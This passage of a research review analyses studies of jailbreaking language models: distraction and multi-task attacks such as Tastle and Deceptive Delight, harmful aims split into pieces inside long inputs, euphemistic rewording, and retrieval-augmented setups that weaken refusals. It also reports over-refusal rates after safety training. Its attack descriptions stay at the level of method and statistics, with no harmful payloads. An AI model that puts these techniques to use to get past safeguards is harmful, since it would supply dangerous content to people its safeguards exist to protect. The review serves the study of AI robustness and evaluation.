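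Saiem and colleagues suggest that the harmless items draw the model's attention away from the harmful one. But in the question lists and dialogues, they also reworded the request to suit the setting. The game didn't require rewording, so it gives a cleaner test of how the surroundings affect the model, though the model also had to act as a player. None of the settings isolates the effect of the harmless items, which would require testing the same wording of the request in the same setting without them.

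*Deceptive Delight*, by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tests a method in which the model writes a story connecting an unsafe topic with harmless ones, then expands on it, over two or three turns. The researchers tried 40 unsafe topics on eight unnamed models, with five versions of each topic and five runs of each version, for 8,000 cases. They turned off the separate content filters so the results would reflect the models' own safeguards.

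The attack success rate averaged 5.8% when the researchers asked about the unsafe topics directly and 64.6% when they used the story. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it at least 3 out of 5 for both harmfulness and quality.

Unit 42 attributes the result to a limited attention span, but two of its own findings fit this explanation poorly. Adding more harmless topics gave the model more to keep track of but didn't reliably make the attack more successful. Answers were also most harmful in the third turn, when the researchers asked only about the unsafe topic and the model had less competing work. From the second turn to the third, the harmfulness score rose by 21% and the quality score by 33%.

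The story itself may matter more than the amount of work. By the third turn, the model had already written about the unsafe topic and was only being asked for more detail. Separating this effect from distraction would require testing a story about the unsafe topic alone, with the same length and number of turns.

### Two tasks in one answer

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, describe an attack known as Tastle. It presents the harmful request as a side task within a complicated main task, then instructs the model to drop the main task and focus on the side task. A second model searches for wording that works across many requests. The best wording succeeded on 70% of 50 requests with Llama 2 7B, 67% with an early version of ChatGPT and 38% with GPT-4. None of the three models complied with any of the requests when given the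 request alone.

They also removed each part of the method in turn. This comparison used a different search setup, so its starting rates are lower.

| Version of the attack | Llama 2 7B | ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both parts | 34% | 34% |
| No complicated main task to hide the request | 2% | 34% |
| No direction to drop the main task | 36% | 8% |

The distracting task was essential against Llama 2 but made no difference against ChatGPT, where the attack depended on the instruction to drop the main task. Each figure comes from a new search on only 50 requests, and the results of repeated searches elsewhere in the study varied by several points or more. Even so, falls from 34% to 2% and from 34% to 8% are too large to dismiss. They show that one attack can work for different reasons on different models, so distraction can't be the general explanation.

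*Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (Tian and Tandon, 2026) varied the number of tasks more systematically. The study combined each of 100 JailbreakBench requests with one to five ordinary language tasks, such as translating or classifying a sentence. Another model rewrote each combination as a single query. The study used 20 queries per request for each number of added tasks, but posed each original request only once.

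With Qwen3-4B, the direct request succeeded for 3% of targets. The share of targets with at least one successful attempt rose to 86% when queries with one harmless task were included, and to 96% when those with up to five tasks were included. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model of the same size with different later training, were 0%, 35% and 73%.

The 3% success rate is based on one attempt per request, while the 86% rate is based on 21. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, a chance of about 9% would produce an 86% success rate over 20 attempts. Even a 3% chance would produce 46%. A fairer baseline would be 20 rewritten versions of each request with no task added.

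Unlike these best-of-many figures, average scores fell when tasks were added. Tian and Tandon used a small judge model to score how fully each answer carried out the request, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.105 on the direct requests, 0.092 with one added task and 0.076 with five. Mistral-7B averaged 0.233, 0.106 and 0.061. With added tasks, a persistent attacker was more likely to get at least one harmful answer, but the typical answer was less useful than the reply to a direct request.

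Tian and Tandon offer an explanation of their own that doesn't rely on overload. They assign each task *i* a probability *εᵢ* of being harmful and estimate the harmfulness of a combination of *k* tasks as the average:

*r* = (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *εₖ*) / *k*

A safety classifier gave the harmful requests an average probability of 0.97 and the added tasks 0.006. By this formula, one added task lowers *r* from 0.97 to 0.49, and five lower it to 0.17. The first task causes the largest drop, and most of the successes also appeared with the first task. But later gains for Qwen3-4B had to be small anyway, because only 14 targets were left after that task. If a model's refusals depended on something like the average harmfulness of the input, even very easy tasks would weaken them.

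Wording also matters when the number and content of the tasks stay the same. When Tian and Tandon had a smaller model write queries for the same combinations of tasks, attack success against Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with up to five tasks was 57% instead of 73%. In the published examples, the rewriting also softened the request or gave it an academic purpose, neither of which makes the tasks harder.

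### Would any unfamiliar format do as well?

Some studies use the word "overload" for inputs that give the model no extra work. In *Cognitive Overload*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked harmful questions in languages other than English, replaced sensitive words with milder ones, or asked models to reason backward from an outcome to the acts behind it. They used 520 instructions from the AdvBench collection and 55 questions from another set, and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase.

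For most models, attacks succeeded more often as a language's word order became less like English. This could reflect greater difficulty or a lack of safety training in those languages. A second experiment helps to distinguish the two. Models usually refused a harmful question in English that followed a harmless exchange in another language. They were much more likely to comply when the harmless exchange was in English and the harmful question was in the other language. Both conversations switched languages, so the language of the harmful question mattered more, and the burden of switching can't explain the difference.

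The word replacements support the same conclusion. Plain paraphrasing did not generally raise attack success, but replacing sensitive words with neutral or positive ones did. The models seem to have relied heavily on particular words to recognize harm. Similarly, 404 Media's *Researchers Jailbreak AI by Flooding It With Bullshit Jargon* reports on an attack called "Information Overload" that adds academic jargon and invented sources but no other tasks.

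Models may produce harmful text because it looks like an ordinary part of the job. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) compares tasks that differ in how naturally they call for harmful text. GPT-5.2 failed in 97% of cases in a genuine workflow for testing a safety classifier, 43% in an invented task with no matching workflow, and 23% in an unrelated question-answering task. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 98%, 94% and 73%. Both models failed least often in the unrelated task, where they should have failed most often if unfamiliarity were the whole explanation.

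*Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found what looks like the opposite. Side questions chosen to be as unrelated as possible to the harmful request raised attack success more than random ones did. The researchers suggest that handling several unrelated subjects overloads the model. They also note that random questions sometimes touch on the harmful topic and may trigger a refusal, which would produce the same result without any overload. The two studies needn't conflict, because the side questions compete with the request, while the classifier workflow gives the model a reason to fulfill it.

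The overload explanation has better support in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026), which presents harmful requests as degraded images of text. Attacks succeeded less often when the model first transcribed the image and then judged the text for safety, as we would expect if reading and judging compete for capacity. But a clean transcript is also closer to the text used in safety training, so the benefit may come from the change of format.

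### Controls that would separate the explanations

An experiment would need to vary difficulty, format and length one at a time. The table lists each explanation's simplest prediction for the share of unsafe answers.

| Change to the added task | Overload | Unfamiliar format | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, with the same length and layout | Rises | No change | No change |
| Stranger layout, with the same difficulty and length | No change | Rises | No change |
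| Longer, with the same difficulty and layout | No change | No change | Rises |

Researchers would have to measure difficulty separately, for example by how often the model completes the added task correctly. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the low scores that load is supposed to explain are also the evidence for load. For reasoning models, they would also have to control the length of the reasoning, because harder problems usually lead to longer reasoning.

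The experiment would also need harmless control questions in the same positions. *Lumen-bench* (2026), for example, pairs harmless tasks with harmful ones for models that use tools. In one pair, the harmless task is to pay an authorized invoice and the harmful task is to pay a bribe. Models completed 82.8% of 3,300 harmless requests. Among the 2,323 pairs in which the model completed the harmless task, it carried out the harmful action in 11.2%. In a test of overload, researchers should also report results for all pairs, because excluding those with failed harmless tasks would exclude the cases where the load was greatest.

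### Why a burdened model can still answer well

A person too distracted to notice a problem would probably also write a poor answer. Upadhayay and colleagues propose that models differ because a model loaded with other tasks relies on knowledge from its early training, which takes less effort to use than its safety rules. They didn't test this directly, and their results don't show that refusing takes more effort than writing a detailed answer.

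The comparison with human working memory is weakest when the added tasks come first. A person in a dual-task experiment does both tasks at once, but in *Cognitive Overload Attack* the model has usually finished the load tasks before it answers the question. A language model doesn't get tired, and its earlier work affects later words only through the text in its context window. It would compute the next word the same way if someone else had written the same solution in the same place. Finished tasks can still weaken refusal through their length or content, but not by using up effort the model needs for the question.

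The context window also differs from human working memory, which holds a few items and loses them quickly. A model can look back at any earlier word in its window, although the research on position shows that models use some of that text poorly. A capacity limit is more plausible when a model handles two unfinished tasks together, because it has to use the same fixed series of computing steps for both each time it produces a word.

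It is also less puzzling that a model can answer a harmful request well when it no longer has to do the other task. Tastle instructs the model to drop the main task. Without that instruction, its success rate against ChatGPT fell from 34% to 8%, and Xiao and colleagues found that answers tended to blend into the main task's scenario. Deceptive Delight got its most detailed answers by returning to the unsafe topic alone.

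Refusing and answering also happen on different time scales. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a chat model without separate reasoning has to decide whether to refuse before its first word. A brief disturbance at that point can prevent a refusal, and the model then still has hundreds of words in which to produce a competent answer.

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request even when it is able to recognize the harm. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024), most models correctly identified the harmful intent behind more than 90% of the jailbreaks in one dataset when asked to analyze it. Without that step, only about 30% of their responses were safe on average, because the models either didn't check for the harm or didn't act on it when they answered.

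Published success rates also make models burdened with other tasks look more capable than they usually are. An attack that tries 20 wordings, or searches through hundreds, counts as a success if the model fails to refuse and answers well on just one of them. In Tian and Tandon's experiment, most answers carried out little of the request, even though nearly every request eventually succeeded against several of the models.

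## Requests stated outright compared with aims the model must infer

In most tests of length and position, the harmful request appears in full somewhere in the input, and the model only has to notice it. Fu and colleagues compared this case with one where scattered pieces only imply the aim. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-pro, which are much newer than those in LongSafety or the haystack study.

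### Four versions of each request

Fu and colleagues made four versions of each of the first 100 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection from 2023. One version includes the request word for word in the text. The others split the aim into two, three or four pieces. The model only has to combine the pieces in the two-piece version, while those in the three-piece version depend on one another in sequence. With four pieces, the model also has to supply a connecting idea that no piece states. A separate model checked all 300 sets and found no piece that stated a whole request. It judged that 295 sets implied the original aim.

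Every version ends with the same neutral question. Each version appears alone, inside 16,000 tokens of unrelated books, and inside 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

The judge model reads the original request and the response but not the books, so it avoids the loss of accuracy on long inputs that may affect LongSafety's judge. Three different judge models gave identical scores to 96 to 97% of responses, although they could still make the same mistakes.

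### Burying a stated request

When the text contained the request word for word, the average safety ratio fell only from 100% with no added text to 95% at 64,000 tokens. At that longest length, six of the 15 models fulfilled none of the 100 requests. The 15 models together gave 82 unsafe responses out of 1,500, and 45 of those came from Gemini-3-flash. The other 14 models averaged a safety ratio of 97%.

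These results contradict the claim that burying a harmful request in a long text is enough to get a model to comply. Gemini-3-flash complied almost half the time, but every other model complied at most 9% of the time. Gemini-3-flash is newer than Gemini-2.5-flash, which scored 91%, so a later release does not guarantee better protection.

However, the books were unrelated to the requests, so this test can't show whether newer models resist on-topic text. On-topic text did more damage than unrelated text in the studies of smaller, older models.

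AdvBench may also be an easy test for stated requests, because developers have had years to train models on its exact sentences. Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 HarmBench requests on the two GPT-oss models. At 64,000 tokens, the smaller model's safety ratio for stated requests was 92%, compared with 99% on AdvBench, and the larger model's was 91%, compared with 98%.

### When no sentence states the aim

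Safety was much lower when the model had to infer the aim. Across the three split versions, the average safety ratio was 55.6% with no added text, 43.2% at 16,000 tokens and 41.9% at 64,000. The table shows nine of the models, with the split versions averaged.

| Model | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
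| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 91% | 8% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 24% | 16% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 | 95% | 56% | 42% |

Most of the loss comes from having to infer the aim, not from input length. The average falls by 58 points between a stated request with no added text and an inferred aim at 64,000 tokens, and 44 of those points are lost even when the input is only a few sentences long. With no added text, splitting the aim into two pieces lowers the average to 60%, three pieces to 54%, and four to 52%, so additional pieces add little to the loss.

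The gap between stated and inferred aims widened with length, from 44.4 points with no added text to 52.6 points at 16,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for these gaps, 40.4 to 48.4 and 49.2 to 56.0, to account for the choice of requests. They caution that the intervals alone don't establish that the increase is statistically significant, but the intervals don't overlap, which is a stricter condition than significance requires. The gap did not change between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

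Individual models also varied widely around the average. GPT-oss-120b lost 51 points in safety between no added text and 64,000 tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 4. Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini-2.5-flash became safer by 16 and 14 points, which is more than chance would easily produce with 100 requests.

The average safety ratio fell by 14 points for inferred aims and only 5 for stated requests, but the ratios for stated requests started near 100%, where even a strong effect of length barely changes the percentage. GPT-oss-120b's odds of responding safely to an inferred aim fell from about 10:1 to 2:3, a factor of 16. If its safety ratio for stated requests had started at 99.9% and the odds had fallen by the same factor, the ratio would have ended at 98.4%. The measured ratio was 98%, so length may weaken safety to the same degree in both cases. The practical difference is still large, because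 the model ended up fulfilling 2% of stated requests and 60% of inferred ones.

### What else changes when the request is in pieces

Fu and colleagues conclude that models are better at refusing harmful requests when the aim is stated outright than when they must infer it. The comparison supports this, but the split versions differ from the stated one in other ways too.

A stated request contains the harmful wording that safety training covers, but the pieces from which a model must infer the aim often don't. In 139 of the 300 sets, the checking model found no sign of harm in any piece. Earlier work by Xu and colleagues suggests that models rely heavily on particular words to recognize harm, so some of the gap may come from the absence of those words rather than the need to infer. Testing a version that states the whole aim in mild words would help separate these two causes.

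The pieces also describe parts of the action and its constraints, while a stated request only names what the user wants. A model that combines the pieces is partly restating its input, so some responses counted as fulfilling the request may have told the user little that the input didn't already contain. Testing the same pieces with and without the stated request would keep the other information equal and show how much the model's response depends on seeing the request.

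The gap between stated requests and inferred aims is robust, but its size varies. On all 520 AdvBench requests, three of the models had an average safety ratio of 97% for stated requests at 64,000 tokens and 47% for inferred aims. Rebuilding the pieces with another model changed GPT-oss-20b's scores by only 3.4 points on average. However, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio for inferred aims at 64,000 tokens was 69% on the HarmBench requests and 40% on AdvBench.

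### How often "safe" means that the model missed the request

Fu and colleagues often describe their results as refusal rates, but their safety ratio counts a response as safe whether the model declined the request or never found it.

Harmless controls show how often a model could be overlooking requests. Fu and colleagues made a harmless counterpart for each request, presented it in the same ways and checked whether the model recovered the aim. When the text stated a harmless request word for word, GPT-oss-20b recovered the aim in 95% of cases with no added text, 90% at 16,000 tokens and 75% at 64,000. Every published control score is a multiple of five, which suggests about 20 questions per condition. If so, the 75% score represents 15 out of 20, with a margin of error of about 19 points.

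If GPT-oss-20b also missed a quarter of the 100 stated harmful requests at 64,000 tokens, it would have detected 75 and fulfilled one, leaving 74 of the 75 (98.7%) unfulfilled. Missed requests could therefore account for a quarter of its safe responses, and it would still seldom fulfill a stated request it detected. Fu and colleagues did not run this control on any other model, so it is unknown how much missed requests contributed to the other 14 models' high ratios.

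When models had to infer the aim, overlooking it seems to have raised the safety ratio only slightly in the three models with controls. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini-3-flash worked out the harmless aims as reliably as GPT-oss-20b, in at least 95% of cases. With harmful aims at the same length, Gemini-3-flash had a safety ratio of 2% for two and three pieces and 14% for four, so it clearly found and combined the information.

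There is no such control for Gemini-2.5-flash, which became safer as the text grew. It may have recognized harmful aims more often in longer texts, or it may have missed more of the pieces.

### Position and spacing

GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio varied little with the position of the pieces. The model's near-perfect control scores make it unlikely that missed pieces hid weaker judgment in the middle of the text.

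The distance between the pieces mattered more for this model. It was safe in 91% of cases with no added text. At 16,000 tokens, that fell to 79% when the pieces were adjacent and 58% when they were scattered, so about 12 points of the loss came with the added text and another 21 with the scattering. The rate was 57% when the pieces were confined to a quarter of the text, so placing them closer together didn't help unless they were adjacent.

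GPT-oss-20b's safety ratio fell from 89% with no added text to 70% with adjacent pieces and 67% with scattered ones. Nearly all of the drop appeared once text was added, even with the pieces adjacent. Although the two models come from the same family, the same length of input apparently weakened their safety in different ways.

### More reasoning makes the models safer

GPT-oss-120b has an adjustable setting for how much it reasons before answering. When the model had to infer the aim, raising this setting made it safer at every length that Fu and colleagues tested.

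| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

With no added text, almost all of the improvement came with medium effort. At 64,000 tokens, going from medium to high effort added another 23 points but more than doubled the amount of reasoning. At high effort, the model still fulfilled more than a third of the requests.

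The ability to reason does not by itself keep a model safe when it must infer a harmful aim. At 64,000 tokens, the reasoning model Gemini-3-pro had a safety ratio of 15% for inferred aims, about the same as the 16% for GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning stage.

Fu and colleagues also examined the reasoning text of GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. They sorted its unsafe responses into those where the model failed to identify the harm and those where it gave a warning but complied.

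| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Failed to identify harm | Warned but complied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The share of unsafe responses fell by about 70 percentage points from low to high reasoning effort, and a drop in failures to identify harm accounts for 60 of those points. This suggests that extra reasoning helps mainly by letting the model notice that the pieces add up to something harmful. However, more than two fifths of the unsafe responses at high effort included a warning, so noticing the harm did not always prevent an unsafe response.

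At low effort the model wrote only about 50 words of reasoning, which left little room to mention harm. In some cases classed as failures to identify harm, the model may have registered it without writing that down.

Fu and colleagues suggest that inferring a request's aim and judging it may compete for a limited amount of reasoning. At low reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b was least safe with the four-piece version, which takes the most work, and extra effort improved safety most there. But the published effort results cover only inferred aims. If low effort also made the model fulfill many more stated requests, which need no inferring, this competition would be a poor explanation.

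What a model reasons about probably matters as much as how long it reasons. Here the model spent the extra reasoning on the harmful material itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, which may seem to contradict these results, long reasoning about a harmless puzzle weakened later refusals.

### Safety training and a safety instruction

Fu and colleagues tested two safety-training methods designed for reasoning models, SafePATH and STAR-1, both applied to the small model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

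| Model | Safe, stated requests | Safe, inferred aims | Over-refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both methods eliminated failures when the request was stated outright, but many remained when the model had to infer the aim. They also made the model refuse well over a third of the harmless questions in XSTest. STAR-1 raised safety on inferred aims by 21 points and over-refusal by 35 points, so much of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. XSTest questions are short and stated in full, so a closer test would split harmless aims into pieces and count how many the trained models refuse.

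A plain instruction gave a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal on larger models. Fu and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's input, to tell the model to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. The safety ratio for inferred aims, averaged over all lengths, rose from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2 and from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1. Over-refusal on 100 sensitive but harmless questions rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 3.3% to 1.7% for GPT-4.1.

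The size of these gains shows that the models could usually recognize the harm when prompted to look for it. Without the instruction, they often answered the neutral question and didn't check for harm. In July 2026, Anthropic also found that safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved how its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations.

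### Developers' tests of current models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than those Fu and colleagues tested. The refusal tests in the companies' system cards and similar reports for 2026 models mostly vary the type of harm, the number of turns or the kind of attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". Its sections on refusals and jailbreaks give no results by input length. A long trajectory also differs from a long document because the model replies many times and an attacker can adjust to each reply.

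One group of OpenAI's tests does resemble the split requests. These tests use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on all of these tests. They measure whether a model can combine signs of danger from several messages, but not whether it does this less well when more text separates those signs.

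Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists its long-context tests under capabilities, where they measure how well the model finds and connects information. It covers harmful requests in a different chapter, under single-turn evaluations. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse by threat, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

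As described, none of these tests poses the same harmful request in both a short and a long input. They give no figures for current models comparable to the 95% and 42% that Fu and colleagues measured at 64,000 tokens. Models show some sign of progress in inferring aims in conversation, since Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier than previous models.

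## Harmful questions asked over retrieved documents

In most tests of long inputs, researchers choose the text that surrounds a harmful request, but in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program selects passages on the question's topic. Companies use RAG so that a model can answer from manuals, internal policies or recent news that it didn't see in training. The retrieved passages are usually short, but in the tests of filler, on-topic text weakened safety more than unrelated text did.

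### From question to answer

A basic RAG system works in four steps.

1. The operator splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them.
2. When a user asks a question, the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it. A common method called BM25 looks for words that a passage shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.
3. The system puts the highest-ranking passages into the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
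4. The model writes the answer.

The instruction to answer from the documents may make a model less likely to refuse, because the model can complete the reading task without considering whether anyone should have the answer. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that run their own searches, suggests that retrieved text may change the model's task from judging a request to summarizing information, or that the instruction to retrieve and answer may outweigh the model's safety instructions. The study did not test these explanations against each other.

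An operator's instruction to use only the retrieved documents pushes the model toward answering a harmful question when the documents contain the answer. When they don't, a model that follows the instruction has to decline, which can make the system look safer.

### Unsafe answers from safe paragraphs

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (about 17) without the paragraphs and 9.2% (about 514) with them, an increase too large to be due to chance. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers barely changed.

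Harmful paragraphs explain little of the increase in unsafe answers. About 95% of the retrieved texts were safe, and Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when the paragraphs were safe. Even a single safe paragraph changed behavior, and adding more tended to make Llama-3-8B less safe. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested also refused less often with one retrieved document, but retrieving more made little further difference.

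An and colleagues describe two ways in which safe text led to unsafe answers. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, offenders can learn what to avoid from a paragraph about how investigators catch them. In other cases, the model added harmful details from its training that were not in the paragraphs.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found more evidence that the model supplies the harmful details itself. They paired 320 harmful requests from HarmBench with real web pages and rated each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open models, the average rating rose from 1.80 with no page to 2.47 with a page pasted into the input. Some of the pages contained the requested information, so the increase can't be attributed to harmless text alone.

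A second setup had the model fetch a page from an address in the request, and grouped the pages by content. Pages that opposed the harmful request, such as safety warnings, still raised the average score to 2.25. Unrelated pages gave 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B went from refusing to writing a detailed bomb threat when given a page about evacuating a building. The harmful details in such responses were often absent from the page, and refusals returned when Nawal and colleagues masked the page's topic-specific words. Both findings fit Lu and colleagues' idea that on-topic text activates what a model already knows. But opposing and supporting pages came from different sites and could differ in length and style, so comparing them with each other is less certain than comparing them with unrelated pages.

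### The same question with four sets of documents

A safe paragraph can still contain the answer to a harmful question, because encyclopedias describe weapons and crimes for legitimate reasons. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separate the safety of a document from whether it contains the answer. Their test has 346 harmful questions, each based on a specific Wikipedia article, and poses each question in four conditions:

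- with no documents;
- with the article that contains the answer;
- with articles on the same topic that don't contain it;
- with random articles on harmless subjects.

Supplying the articles directly rules out a poor retriever, which could miss the harmful article and make the model look safe. Another model checked that the on-topic articles did not answer the question. In the condition meant to include the answer, the same model rated the article as fully answering 58% of the questions and partly answering the rest.

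A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. All five models gave unsafe responses most often when they had the article with the answer. With on-topic articles, the unsafe response rates of Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about the same as without documents, or lower. Phi's rate was slightly higher but still very low, and Qwen's was clearly higher. Every model gave unsafe responses least often with random articles.

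Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often a response contained the specific harmful information in a reference answer. The table shows this accuracy, which differs from the share of unsafe responses. The last column shows accuracy on harmless questions from another benchmark when the model had a document with the answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | On-topic | Random | Harmless questions, answer present |
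|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 87.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 84.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 82.4% |

The large increases in the second column don't prove that documents weakened refusals. A model that is willing to answer but doesn't know the answer will also become more accurate once it has the right article. On the harmless questions, where refusal plays no role, every model's accuracy without documents was below 10%. The categories with the largest rises in unsafe responses were mostly technical, such as explosives, drugs and cyberattacks, which fits the explanation that the models had lacked the information. Under either explanation, someone running a RAG system faces the risk that users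 will get harmful answers.

The last column gives a rough idea of how much each model held back when it had the answer. Llama and Phi answered fewer than half as many harmful questions correctly as harmless ones, so their safeguards were probably still stopping many answers. Ministral and Qwen did about as well on both kinds of question, which suggests they withheld very little. These comparisons are approximate because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty and scoring.

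Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected models that use documents well to be less safe, since they would also find harmful answers more easily. Instead, accuracy on harmless questions correlated negatively with accuracy on harmful ones (−0.70), though with only five models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. All five models used documents competently, so an inability to use documents doesn't explain why Llama and Phi gave fewer harmful answers.

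With on-topic articles, Qwen gave more unsafe answers than with no documents, but the number with the specific information rose only from about 55 to 60. Many of the additional unsafe answers were therefore probably general advice. In one published example, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With on-topic articles, it said they lacked the details, then offered general guidance. With random articles, it said only that the details were missing.

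### Unwillingness and inability

A model may decline a harmful question because it classifies the request as harmful or because it can't find the answer in the documents. Most refusal rates include both kinds of refusal, but only the first shows that a safeguard worked.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model sort refusals by the reason given. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic articles, and more common still with random ones. The same model could give different reasons for refusing the same question. With no documents, Phi declined one question because helping to cause fatal accidents would be inappropriate, but with articles about gardening, it replied that the documents contained nothing on the subject.

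The difference matters when the collection changes. Ministral gave the specific harmful information for about 3 of the 346 questions with random articles and about 314 with the right article. A company that tested Ministral only on unrelated documents might conclude that it was safe, then lose nearly all of that apparent protection by adding one relevant article to the collection. The user could also supply the missing text. Qwen ended its reply about random articles with a request for more relevant documents, which invites another attempt, unlike a refusal on principle.

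Declining for lack of information is still useful in a RAG system because it reduces invented answers, whether or not the question is harmful. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models answer when the documents are clear and refuse when the documents leave the answer uncertain. A model could score well on this test and still help with any harmful question that its documents answer clearly.

Refusals are easier to interpret when the documents contain the harmful information, because inability is then an unlikely explanation. With random documents, a low rate of unsafe answers may only mean that the model didn't have the information.

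Sorting refusals by the stated reason is less reliable. The labels matched those of human reviewers about 85% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the reviewers thought the response wasn't a refusal, because the model apologized for missing information and then answered from general knowledge. The count of refusals for lack of information is therefore probably too high. A model may also mention missing documents when it has recognized the harm, so the stated reason doesn't prove why it refused.

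Harmful text in retrieved passages can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), harmful passages steeply raised how often Llama-3-8B refused such questions, while harmless passages hardly affected it. Increasing the number of passages from three to seven, with the same mix of harmful and harmless text, led to roughly 20 to 25% more refusals.

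Together with An and colleagues' results, this suggests that Llama-3-8B's refusals depended on the whole input rather than the user's question alone. The model was more likely to answer harmful questions when they came with harmless paragraphs, and more likely to refuse harmless questions when they came with harmful passages. Tian and Tandon's idea that refusal depends on the average harmfulness of an input would explain both results. But it would also predict that random documents weaken safety at least as much as on-topic ones, and neither RAG-Safety-Bench nor the web-page study found this.

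### How far the judges agree

The three classifiers in RAG-Safety-Bench often disagreed. Cohen's kappa for each pair was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Overall, Llama Guard flagged 14% of responses, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. The differences were much larger within some categories. ShieldGemma, which checks for only four kinds of harm, flagged 0.2% of responses about fraud and scams, while WildGuard flagged 16%. Requiring two votes in that category was therefore nearly the same as requiring both Llama Guard and WildGuard to flag the response.

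Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found accurate responses that the classifiers probably should have flagged but didn't, typically descriptions of past events and nonviolent crimes. Others gave the harmful information with a note that it was for educational purposes. The overall pattern across the four conditions was similar for each classifier, so the ranking of the conditions is more reliable than any single rate.

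A judge can also change its verdict if it reads the retrieved documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety classifiers on the same responses with and without harmless Wikipedia text added to the question. The verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases on average. Human reviewers checked 150 of the changes and found that 64% went from right to wrong. The researchers conclude that the added text often made classifiers miss harm they had previously caught. A judge that reads the documents could therefore make RAG look safer than it is, which is also a risk with LongSafety's judge.

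### Why the results for on-topic text differ

An and colleagues found that safe paragraphs made Llama-3-8B much less safe, while RAG-Safety-Bench found that on-topic articles had no such effect on Llama-3.1-8B. RAG-Safety-Bench's smaller number of questions doesn't explain the difference, because a rise of 7.6 percentage points, as in Llama-3-8B, would have meant about 26 more unsafe answers, enough to notice.

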